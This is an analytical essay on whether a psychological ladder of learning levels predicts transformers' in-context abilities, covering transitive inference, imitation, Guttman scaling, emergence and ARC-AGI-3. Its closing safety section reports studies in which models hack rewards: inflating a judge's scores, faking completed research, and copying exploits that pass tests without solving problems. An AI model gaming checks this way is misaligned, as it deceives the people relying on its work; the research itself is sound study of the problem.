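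Fang and Rajan also found that the model still chose the correct moves when they hid the squares between its position and the goal, so it was probably not tracing a route. They propose that it places its position and the goal on an internal plane and moves in the direction of the goal. This method cannot work in a branching maze. A model trained on such mazes marked the stored steps on the path between the entrance and the reward, and otherwise tended to go back towards the entrance.

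These shortcuts look like better evidence of a map than those of Tolman's rats, but they don't show that the model discovered the shape of the space from the walk. Every training grid had the same layout, so the weights could already contain the geometry. The model then only had to work out which observation belonged to which square.

### Transitive inference

If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Psychologists test this transitive inference by training animals only on neighbouring pairs and then presenting pairs of items that never appeared together in training. Pairs that include the top or bottom item are poor tests, because an animal can learn that the top item is always the right choice and the bottom item always the wrong one.

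In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on rankings of seven images. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the weights could store it, and the model ranked new pairs correctly more often than chance. Like people and animals, it did better when the items were further apart. When the ranking changed with every prompt and the questions covered only neighbouring pairs, the model learned those pairs perfectly but showed no transitive inference. It had developed induction heads that looked up each pair and copied its answer.

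A simple account explains the success of in-weights learning. Suppose the model gives each item a score *r* and compares two items by subtraction. Then

*r*(A) − *r*(D) = [*r*(A) − *r*(B)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(C)] + [*r*(C) − *r*(D)]

Training makes each difference on the right positive, so the difference on the left must also be positive, and larger than any of them. The model therefore gets the right answer without reasoning about the relation, and distant pairs are easiest.

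Here in-weights learning generalised better than in-context learning, the reverse of the codebook results. The difference seems to depend on what training rewards. The in-context model could succeed by copying, without learning a ranking. It did learn transitive inference when Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in its training, or when they first trained it to fit linear functions from examples in the prompt.

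Geerts and colleagues also gave seven pretrained language models ranking problems with a hint to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. All but the smallest did better with the number line, especially when the ranking did not match common knowledge, as in "goldfish are larger than whales". This is weak evidence that the models infer transitivity by themselves, because the number-line hint nearly states that the relation is transitive.

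### Copying an action, a goal or a successful choice

Social learning includes at least three processes that an experiment needs to separate. In imitation, the learner copies what the demonstrator does. In emulation, it tries to achieve the same result, perhaps in another way. It can also learn from someone else's rewards, by choosing what they were rewarded for choosing.

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes an experiment that separates imitation from emulation. Chimpanzees watched a person use a tool to get a reward from a puzzle box. When the box was opaque, they copied all the person's actions. When it was transparent, they could see that some actions had no effect, and left them out.

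The examples in an ordinary prompt are demonstrations only in a loose sense. If a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour", then "bonjour" is both the action and the result, and there is no reward. A model that repeats "bonjour" is copying the action, as in contextual entrainment. A model that answers "au revoir" to "goodbye" has evidently identified the goal, but it may only have recognised a familiar task. Separating imitation from emulation requires a task in which different actions can lead to the same result.

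Such tasks exist in robotics. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) describes a useful control for a system that is not a language model. The scene stays the same while the demonstration changes between opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting it on a plate. If the robot's behaviour changes to match, the demonstration must have caused the change. But the demonstrations differ in both actions and goal, so the robot could be copying either. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents sometimes changed the order of operations, which looks more like emulation. But without a comparison in which the agents see no demonstration, it is unclear whether they would have chosen the same goal anyway.

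A text version of the puzzle box would be easy to build. The log could show someone turning a dial, which changes nothing, and then pulling a lever, which opens a box. An imitator should turn the dial too, while an emulator should skip it and, if the lever is missing, find another way to open the box. In another version, the demonstrator would choose between two boxes and find little in the chosen one. A model that learns from the demonstrator's reward should try the other box. The experimenter would need to swap the names and include logs without a demonstrator.

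Most experiments with several language models concern choices and payoffs. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had groups of ten agents play a bandit task with 25 options for 100 rounds. Before choosing, an agent could look at another's last choice and payoff, but thinking about whom to watch used up part of its limit of 4,096 tokens per round. A simple algorithm that could watch others earned more than one that could not, so social learning could raise payoffs in this task.

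The three language models gained no clear advantage from watching others. When agents could watch others, total reward was 1.5% higher for Qwen3-14B, 4.0% higher for Ministral-3-14B, and 20.7% lower for GPT-OSS-20B than when they could not. Reward per token was lower for all three, though the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS. Qwen's agents sometimes ran out of tokens before choosing anything.

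The problem was that the group soon settled on a few options and stopped looking for better ones, not that agents chose poorly what to copy. In 93.2% of comparable cases, the option that a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found by itself. But this may not mean that agents paid attention to the payoffs, because if most of the group has already found good options, an agent can do well by copying anyone.

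*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) suggests that some language-model agents imitate others' positions rather than learn from their payoffs. Its standard language-model agents copied others 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.87 to 0.90 for two algorithms that took payoffs into account, but only 0.25 for the language-model agents. The paper's interpretation is plausible, but the low correlation could also mean that the agents noticed the payoffs and used them badly. Swapping the displayed payoffs between two neighbours would test this, since an agent that learns from others' rewards should switch to copying the other neighbour.

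When there is no reward to observe, models copy others selectively. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often twelve models adopted a group's answer. The six that were most reliable on their own adopted it 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 line-judging experiment. Each model tended to conform most on the hardest tasks, as expected if models treat other answers as evidence and rely on them more when uncertain of their own.

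## Does the ladder predict when new abilities appear?

There is little evidence so far that the ladder predicts when new abilities appear. No known study has tested one language model on all of Thomas's levels, and the partial results fit other explanations at least as well. In small transformers, the mix of training data largely determines which kind of learning appears. A large model can succeed at a task it previously failed when only the surrounding software changes.

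The ladder is useful for prediction only if a model that passes one level also passes every level below it, and models gain the levels in order as they grow or train for longer. A developer whose new model had just learned class concepts could then expect conditional rules next. Each level also has to depend on the ones below it, not just be harder. Most children can name the colours before the planets, for example, but they don't need the colours to learn the planets.

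### Guttman scaling

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out how to check whether a set of pass-or-fail tests forms a single order. In a perfect Guttman scale, the number of tests someone passes is enough to tell which ones. Real data rarely fit perfectly, so researchers calculate how closely they fit, using a formula that Linacre (2000) gives in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*:

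coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors / total responses

An error is a result that doesn't fit the order, and the usual benchmark is 0.90. Suppose five invented models take tests of four of Thomas's levels:

| Model | Habituation | Classical conditioning | Class concepts | Conditional rules | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
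| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| D | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

Model D passes three tests, so in a perfect scale it would pass the first three and fail the last. Instead, it fails habituation and passes conditional rules, which makes two errors in 20 responses and a coefficient of 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. Some researchers count only the fewest results that would have to change to make the row fit. By that count D has one error, because a pass in habituation would complete the row, and the coefficient is 0.95.

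Either figure sounds better than it is. If each model passed or failed each test by the toss of a coin, the coefficient would still average about 0.63 by the first method and 0.80 by the second. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a university handout, shows a common correction. Someone who guessed the most frequent result for each level in the table would be right 70% of the time. The coefficient of scalability measures how much of the remaining distance the scale covers:

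(0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67

By convention, anything above 0.60 is acceptable, so these five models would pass as a scale even though one of them contradicts the ladder.

Reproducibility also depends on which models are tested. Linacre's simulations show that it rises when the people tested differ more in ability. A sample of GPT-2 and this year's best models would score close to 1, because a row of only passes or only failures can't contain an error. Linacre concludes that these coefficients are of little use for judging data quality. For the ladder, it is more informative to ask why each model like D failed.

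The usual procedure sorts the tests by how many people pass them, which can also hide results that contradict the ladder. Suppose all five models failed habituation and the other results stayed the same. The usual procedure would make habituation the top level and give a perfect coefficient of 1.00, while Thomas's order would give 0.60 by the first method. A test of the ladder therefore has to fix the order before anyone sees the results.

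### Do existing results break the order?

For real models, most cells in such a table are empty, and the results in the rest come from different tasks. GPT-4 is one of the few models that researchers have tested at several levels. It labelled 98.7% of the late objects correctly under propositional rules, but with most prompts it failed to find the best of five buttons. Taken at face value, these results mean that it passed level 7 and failed level 3, much like model D.

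Neither result is reliable enough to support that conclusion, because GPT-4 could have memorized many of the labels, and the button task requires exploration as well as learning from reward. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model.

Other apparent failures at the lower levels are no more convincing. Models did badly at suppressing habits on IMPLICITMEMBENCH, but the benchmark had no unpaired control, and signal learning in Thomas's sense does not require inhibition. Slow reversal concerns speed, which Thomas deliberately left out of the ladder. Evidence for habituation is missing, so its cell is empty. Entering a failure there would lower the coefficient, as in the invented example, even though we would have learned nothing about the models.

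Transformers are still most likely to depart from the ladder's order at habituation. The definition of a conditional rule doesn't require a response that weakens with repetition, and transformers may lack the fading memory that recovery seems to need. If a model learned conditional rules but failed a fair habituation test in several formats, we could reasonably conclude that transformers don't need habituation (level 1) to learn conditional rules (level 7).

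### The order in which skills appear during training

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, came closest to testing the second requirement. They used copies of open models that developers had saved during training and released. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave these copies 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. One composite task is to put a verb in its "-ing" form and capitalize every letter, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING".

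Skills appeared in a similar order in all the models, with a rank correlation between pairs of models that averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic came near the end. The early appearance of copying fits what Olsson and colleagues found about induction heads.

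Whether the later skills depend on the earlier ones is less clear. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. This is surprising because writing "RUNNING", for example, requires both the right form and capitals. The three cases where the composite came before both components all involved giving the first letter of a word, so that test may be at fault.

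The 54 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. When a task never passed the threshold, Liu and colleagues gave it a date after the end of training, so a composite that a model never learned could not count against the hypothesis. The threshold can create a delay by itself. If a model gets each of two components right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The components have then passed an 80% threshold but the composite hasn't, even if the model learned to combine them immediately.

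The agreement between models dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach a fraction of a poor score early without being able to do the task. This is plausible, but the stable order may still mainly reflect how difficult the tasks are.

The tasks also don't match Thomas's levels. In one of the logic tasks, the model reads that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, and then has to say whether the ground is wet. The model only has to apply a conditional it was given, while Thomas's animals had to learn one from experience. But the same saved copies would still allow a good test of the ladder. Researchers could test every copy for habituation, signal learning, sameness and conditional rules under controlled conditions, and publish the full curves so that the result would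 not depend on one threshold.

Liu and colleagues also predicted learning curves without using any levels. They represented each task by a function vector, an average of the activations the model produces when it does the task correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. Across models, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation. When they compared composites only with simple tasks, the average error rose in every model, so the composites had something in common that their component tasks lacked.

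This method can reconstruct the history of an ability, but it can't predict an ability that no model has yet, because extracting a function vector requires a model that already does the task correctly.

### What training data predict

Another way to predict when abilities appear is to look at which ones the training data make useful, regardless of their order on the ladder. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that small transformers learned from context when examples of the same class came in bursts and when there were many rare classes. Natural language has both features. A surname may appear many times in one news story and then not again for thousands of pages, so a reader has to learn from the story whom it refers to.

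Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested whether people respond to training data in the same way as transformers, using experiments with 530 participants in total. On each trial, a participant saw a ring of images and digits with another image in the centre, and answered with a digit. The right digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. The researchers didn't explain this rule, but they showed participants the right answer after each training trial. Participants could either discover the rule or memorise the digit for each image.

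The experimenters varied how often each image appeared, making the frequency of the *r*th most common image proportional to 1/*r*ᵅ. With *α* = 0, all images were equally common. With *α* = 4, a single image accounted for 92% of trials. One test used new images, so that only the rule could help. Another showed a familiar image in the centre and only new ones in the ring, so that only memory could help. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

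| Learner and training | New images (rule) | Familiar images (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| People, *α* = 0 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, *α* = 4 | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, *α* = 0 | About 100% | About 10% |
| Transformers, *α* = 4 | About 10% | About 100% |

The transformers had two attention layers with one head each. Both kinds of learner switched from rule to memory at around *α* = 1. A preregistered replication with new participants gave the same results. Feed-forward networks and LSTMs (an older recurrent design) could also learn the training task, but they did not learn to use the context.

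This pattern can't fit any Guttman scale, because one group passes the memory test and fails the rule test while the other does the reverse, so either order of the two tests produces errors. Memory for separate items resembles Thomas's level 5, and the clockwise rule is closer to the levels above it. The failures don't show that the learners were incapable, since each group's training gave it little reason to learn the other strategy. Even so, a forecaster could have predicted a learner's result on one test from *α*, but not from knowing only that it had passed the other.

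After training on an equal mix of the two kinds of data (*α* = 0 and *α* = 2), 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people had learned both strategies. When the varied trials came before the repetitive ones, people learned the rule better than in the opposite order and remembered the images just as well. Transformers forgot the first strategy while learning the second, whichever came first. Their forgetting is hard to reconcile with any ladder in which learners keep the lower levels as they reach higher ones.

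Ku and colleagues borrowed their predictions from evolutionary biology. A species tends to evolve fixed traits when its environment is stable, and flexible ones when the environment changes and offers reliable cues. For a transformer, stability means the right answers stay the same from one training step to the next, and reliability means the examples in the prompt are correct. Ku and colleagues varied both in 819 training runs. In the character task, each of 1,623 handwritten characters had one of two labels, which could flip between steps. The labels in the prompt were correct 50% to 100% of the time.

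Reliable prompts favoured in-context learning, as predicted, and very stable labels favoured in-weights learning. The change was abrupt: the reliability of the prompt mattered most up to a label stability of about 0.95 (the correlation between a character's labels at successive steps), and the models switched to in-weights learning only when stability was near 1.

How often each character is tested helps to explain why. With 128 test items per step, a given character is the test item about once every 13 steps. At a stability of 0.95, its label matches the previous one only about 76% of the time, so memorising it is of limited use. At 0.999, the label matches 99% of the time. The exact position of the switch therefore probably depends on the number of characters and the batch size, and would not carry over to a large language model.

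The order in which the two kinds of learning appear also varies. Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning could emerge early and then fade as training continued, with in-weights learning taking over. Ku and colleagues saw the same fading with stable characters, but the opposite sequence with sine curves, where reliance on context grew later. When they reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which made memorising easier, the models relied on their weights first and on the context later.

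Ku and colleagues conclude that a transformer first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. Ku, Griffiths and Chan's conference slides, *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, support this by adding up the prediction losses during training. By this measure, the strategy that was easier to learn in one task was the harder one in the other. The experiment with 100 characters is better evidence, because it changed how hard the strategies were to learn and reversed the order in which the transformer adopted them.

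These accounts predict the balance between learning from context and learning in weights, not whether conditioning comes before concepts. Results from other small transformers suggest that the approach extends further. Geerts and colleagues' models showed transitive inference from context once their training included distant pairs, and Qiao's softmax models learned to prefer the latest pairing once training rewarded it. In both cases, the content of the training predicted the new ability better than the ability's place in any hierarchy did. The approach is much harder to apply to a large model, because nobody can easily measure how often its training text rewards a given kind of learning.

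### Are sudden jumps real?

Even if the ladder put abilities in the correct order, it would not predict when each one appears. Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden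 jump in ability.

This explains some jumps but not all. Olsson and colleagues saw a change in the loss when induction heads formed, and the loss reflects even small improvements. A jump can also appear when an average combines opposite trends, which can cancel out until both rise. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) separates easy from hard questions in six multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse before it got better, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then rose steadily. The paper uses the separate curves to forecast where the jump will come.

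Even if an ability seems to appear suddenly only because of how it is scored, the jump can still matter to someone planning ahead, since a program with one wrong token may not run. They could anticipate the jump by tracking a finer measure of the same ability, but performance at the level below is not such a measure. A model's score on class concepts doesn't indicate how close it is to learning a conditional rule.

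### One ladder or several scales?

A ladder gives each model a single position. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) examines whether one general ability could explain model performance. According to Liu and colleagues, its analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. If these vary separately, a model can be ahead of another in reasoning but behind it in comprehension, and a single ranking will misplace it.

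Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and how unusual or long a question is. They also estimated the level that each of 15 models could reach on each scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

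The profiles predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on text similarity or fine-tuning did, especially for new tasks. In the profiles, scores for knowledge depended mostly on model size, while written reasoning improved scores for logic, abstraction and understanding other minds. A large model without written reasoning could therefore score higher on knowledge than a smaller model with it, but lower on logic.

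Zhou and colleagues predict how a model they have already tested will do on new questions, which is easier than predicting what next year's model will do. Still, their forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong, and they explain a model's failures by identifying the ability it lacks. Thomas's levels could become scales of this kind, with each level scored separately and no assumption about their order.

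### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a recent set of invented games for which a forecast would have been valuable. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no rules and no description of the goal. The prompt tells models only that they are playing a game and should win. A player has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and carry out a plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People with no special training could solve every game.

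The score for each completed level compares the number of actions a model used, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and later levels count more than early ones. In March 2026, all the leading models scored below 1%.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
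| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | Not reported |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are the model's best in each setup and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures are also from ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

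The scoring makes this rise look more sudden than it was. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people do. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, at close to that limit, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.27%, so the March models may have learned a little about many games. Squaring also makes steady progress look abrupt. A model that goes from using 5 times the human number of actions to using 1.25 times raises its score on a level from 4% to 64%. But no formula could turn near-total failure on the later levels into success, so most of the improvement was real.

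Passing a level of Thomas's ladder would not have predicted the later change in game scores. In the experiment by Minegishi and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched relations between objects on every trial. If that counts as a relative class concept, the ladder implies that these models could also learn from consequences and perform chains of actions. Those abilities would have helped in the games, but all three models scored 0.5% or less. A forecaster who trusted the ladder would have been far too optimistic in March and would have had no reason to expect a change by September.

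Chaining, Thomas's fourth level, looks like a better candidate, because a game requires many actions that depend on one another and agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. But at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when only the setup changed. With the reasoning setting at "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard setup and 96.7% with the provider's. How much the model could carry from one turn to the next affected its score more than how much it reasoned, and Thomas's levels don't account for this.

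The headline of Constantin's 2026 article *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in the other direction. The standard setup also uses a harness (software that connects a model to a task), though a simple one, and GPT-6 Astra scored more than a hundred times as high with it as any of the March models had. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so some details of the original announcement may have changed.

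ARC Prize, which designed the games, did not foresee the result either. It had expected that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. In the provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next.

Success in the games doesn't show which kind of learning produced it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that keeps a map of the states it has visited and systematically tries new actions. Without extensive training, the program far outperformed the language models of the time on an early version of the benchmark. A model might also succeed by searching, inferring a rule or recognising a familiar kind of puzzle, and these methods would belong to different levels of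 the ladder or to none.

The best warning in March was in the benchmark's own paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around three other games, though it stayed at 0.0% on another. The model could evidently play at least some of the games once other software supplied the strategy. A forecaster would have learned more from repeating that comparison with each new model, and recording how much outside help it still needed, than from knowing which of Thomas's levels the model had reached.

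## Does the ladder help to foresee safety problems?

The ladder has not helped to foresee safety problems so far. Four safety problems depend on what a model picks up from its context: it may exploit a flawed reward, drift in its beliefs, give a bad answer because of a little bad text, or behave differently when it seems to be in a test. The ladder would help to foresee one of these if the problem clearly belonged to one level, and if knowing that a model had reached that level gave a better forecast than simply expecting stronger models to use more of their context. None of the four meets both conditions. The procedures that psychologists use to study conditioning are more useful, because they suggest safety tests that researchers have barely tried.

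### Exploiting a flawed reward

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers first saw it in training. In 2016, for example, OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race.

Reward hacking can also happen while the weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, with a different prompt, acted as a judge that scored and criticised each draft. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who liked the last drafts less than the earlier ones. But a copy of the judge that saw only one draft at a time gave scores close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a flaw in how the model judges writing, this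 copy should have overrated them too, so the inflated scores probably came largely from the shared conversation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was smaller with GPT-4. The paper also describes a study by Alexander Pan's group, in which models revised tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic.

Models can also discover an exploit that they would otherwise almost never use. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) used a task in which a model could get a high reward only by making unfinished research look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when it saw its low reward, wrote a reflection and tried again in the same context. Other models reached rates of up to 97%, and the more capable ones needed fewer attempts.

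This resembles instrumental learning, Thomas's third level, except that each run ended as soon as the exploit succeeded, so no reward could strengthen it. The models learned only that their honest attempts scored badly, and were then prompted to think of an improvement. The experiment also lacked a condition with uninformative rewards, which would have separated the effect of the reward from that of repeated reflection.

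*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) ran that control on ordinary coding problems and a text-based science game. Models saw their earlier attempts with true, flipped, random or no rewards, and improved almost equally in all four conditions. In a second experiment, which used the same earlier attempts in every condition, the true reward beat both the flipped and the random one in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and task. In another 133, the model improved but the true reward had no such advantage, and in the remaining 213 the model did not improve.

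The count of 14 probably understates the influence of reward, because ties counted against the true reward. If reward made no difference and scores never tied, the true reward would still have come first in about a third of the 147 combinations that improved, or 49. Since 14 is far below that, ties must have been common, and they are weak evidence for or against an effect of reward. The results also differ from those of Monea and colleagues, who eliminated most of the learning by inverting the feedback. Their models needed feedback to find the right label, whereas a coding problem already describes what the program should do.

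A model can also pick up an exploit by reading examples of it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models example programs written by an agent that had learned to pass automatic tests without solving the problem. After ten examples, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's own programs used such an exploit, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. As a control, examples from agents that had received only part of the training produced almost no exploits. Picking up an exploit this way is closer to imitation than to learning from one's own rewards.

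Feedback also made a difference. When GPT-5.5's first program failed and the model could revise it, the model used an exploit in 24.9% of cases. This rate covers only tasks the model had first failed, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.4%. But a test of first answers alone would have missed the problem.

A model that repeats a strange loop is not always exploiting its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models a text version of a boat race. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao call the loop reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4 points of visible reward, compared with 24.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, so it was stuck in a strategy that was poor even by the flawed measure.

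Level 3 allows for reward hacking, since an animal that learns from rewards will learn whatever earns them. But this applies to every learner at level 3 or above, so it does not help predict which models will exploit a reward or when. Researchers had better reasons for concern from what they had already seen during training. The expectation that a model will learn whatever earns rewards fits the results of McKee-Reid and colleagues, but not the smaller gap in GPT-4 or the very different copying rates of the recent Claude and GPT models.

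### Beliefs that drift

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the views models gave before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, the rate rose to 72.7%.

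In another experiment, models answered 51 survey questions, for example on gun control, before and after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words. Grok-4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models' actions also changed, but not always to the same extent as their stated views. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 made a different choice in 40% of practical tasks, but changed its stated views much less often.

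The share of changed answers overstates the influence of the texts. GPT-5's answers moved by a net 7.2 percentage points in the conservative direction after conservative texts, and by 1.4 points in the progressive direction after progressive ones. If both kinds of text count equally, the average net shift was 4.3 points, so about a third of the changed answers moved against the text. Some of these changes may be random variation. The researchers could have measured this variation by having the models read irrelevant texts of the same length.

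Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text matter. On ten selected topics, Grok-4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each topic left the rate between 83% and 90%. Showing only the ten most relevant sentences produced a rate of 77%, and showing only the fifty most relevant produced 90%. The relevant sentences and the rest of the text each had nearly the full effect alone, so the experiment does not show which has more influence when both are present, although Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information.

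Belief drift has no obvious place on the ladder, because the model gets no reward and no cue signals an outcome. A closer match is contextual entrainment, in which words become more probable because they have appeared in the prompt. However, hiding the relevant sentences should have weakened a simple version of entrainment.

The plain expectation does somewhat better, since it at least implies that reading will influence a model. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Jiayi Geng, reports that more capable models often shift more. GPT-5 did so in debates, but when the models did their own research on a topic, it changed only 1.7% of its stated views, the least of the six models tested.

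### A little bad context

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, gave models questions with 20 short passages and varied how many of the passages were inappropriate, for example by containing fake news or private data. With one bad passage, the quality score of a small Qwen2 model fell from 74.1 to 61.9. Another 18 lowered it by only 14.1 more points. GPT-4o's score fell by 23% when one piece of fake news was added to 20 accurate passages. Part of the initial drop comes from the scoring, because half of the score depends on whether the answer repeats bad content, which it can't do when none of the passages are bad.

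Wang and colleagues explain the curve with an adapted Rescorla-Wagner rule. They define *V*ᵢ as the probability that the model bases its answer on passages of type *i*. Each new passage of that type changes it by

Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(*λ* − *V*ᵢ − *γ* Σⱼ *V*ⱼ)

The sum covers all the other types. In the standard rule, *γ* is 1. The paper also assumes that *λ* is 1 and that all the probabilities add up to 1. Under these assumptions the bracket is always zero, so a new passage would have no effect at all. The adapted rule therefore needs a *γ* below 1, which gives

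Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(1 − *γ*)(1 − *V*ᵢ)

(The published version divides by 1 − *γ* instead of multiplying by it, but this makes little difference once the researchers fit the constants to data.) Each new passage now moves *V*ᵢ a fixed fraction of the way to 1. The change depends only on the type's own strength, so the adaptation no longer has the shared prediction error that explains blocking.

The researchers fitted the constants to some of the models' responses and found that the predicted curves resembled the rest. They did not compare the rule with a rival, and many rules produce a steep drop that levels off. One is a weighted average, similar to softmax attention, in which each bad passage counts *w* times as much as a good one. With *n* bad passages out of 20, their share of the influence is

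*wn* / (*wn* + 20 − *n*)

The table compares the two rules with the Qwen2 results, assuming that quality falls in proportion to the influence of the bad passages. Both rules have constants chosen to match the results for 1 and 19 bad passages, which makes *w* about 16.

| Bad passages out of 20 | Measured quality | Adapted Rescorla-Wagner rule | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
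| 1 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| 19 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 47.8 |

Both rules predict too steep a fall, but the weighted average comes closer at every intermediate point. The fit therefore adds little support for the analogy. Testing for blocking would be more informative, because simple averaging does not produce it.

*Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea more broadly, but it is not independent support, because five of its seven authors also worked on the earlier paper. It calls the Rescorla-Wagner framework a "conceptual analogy" and acknowledges that a full computational model is missing. The paper attributes the large effect of rare passages to their salience but does not measure salience separately, so the explanation would fit any influential passage. It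 also reports a beneficial case, in which a few excerpts of non-standard Swahili, less than 5% of the context, helped a model infer Kenyan users' health concerns.

Wang and colleagues trained models to judge which passages were inappropriate before answering, and the Qwen2 model's quality then stayed between 74 and 78 however many were inappropriate. But this remedy does not calculate an associative strength, so its success is not evidence for the rule.

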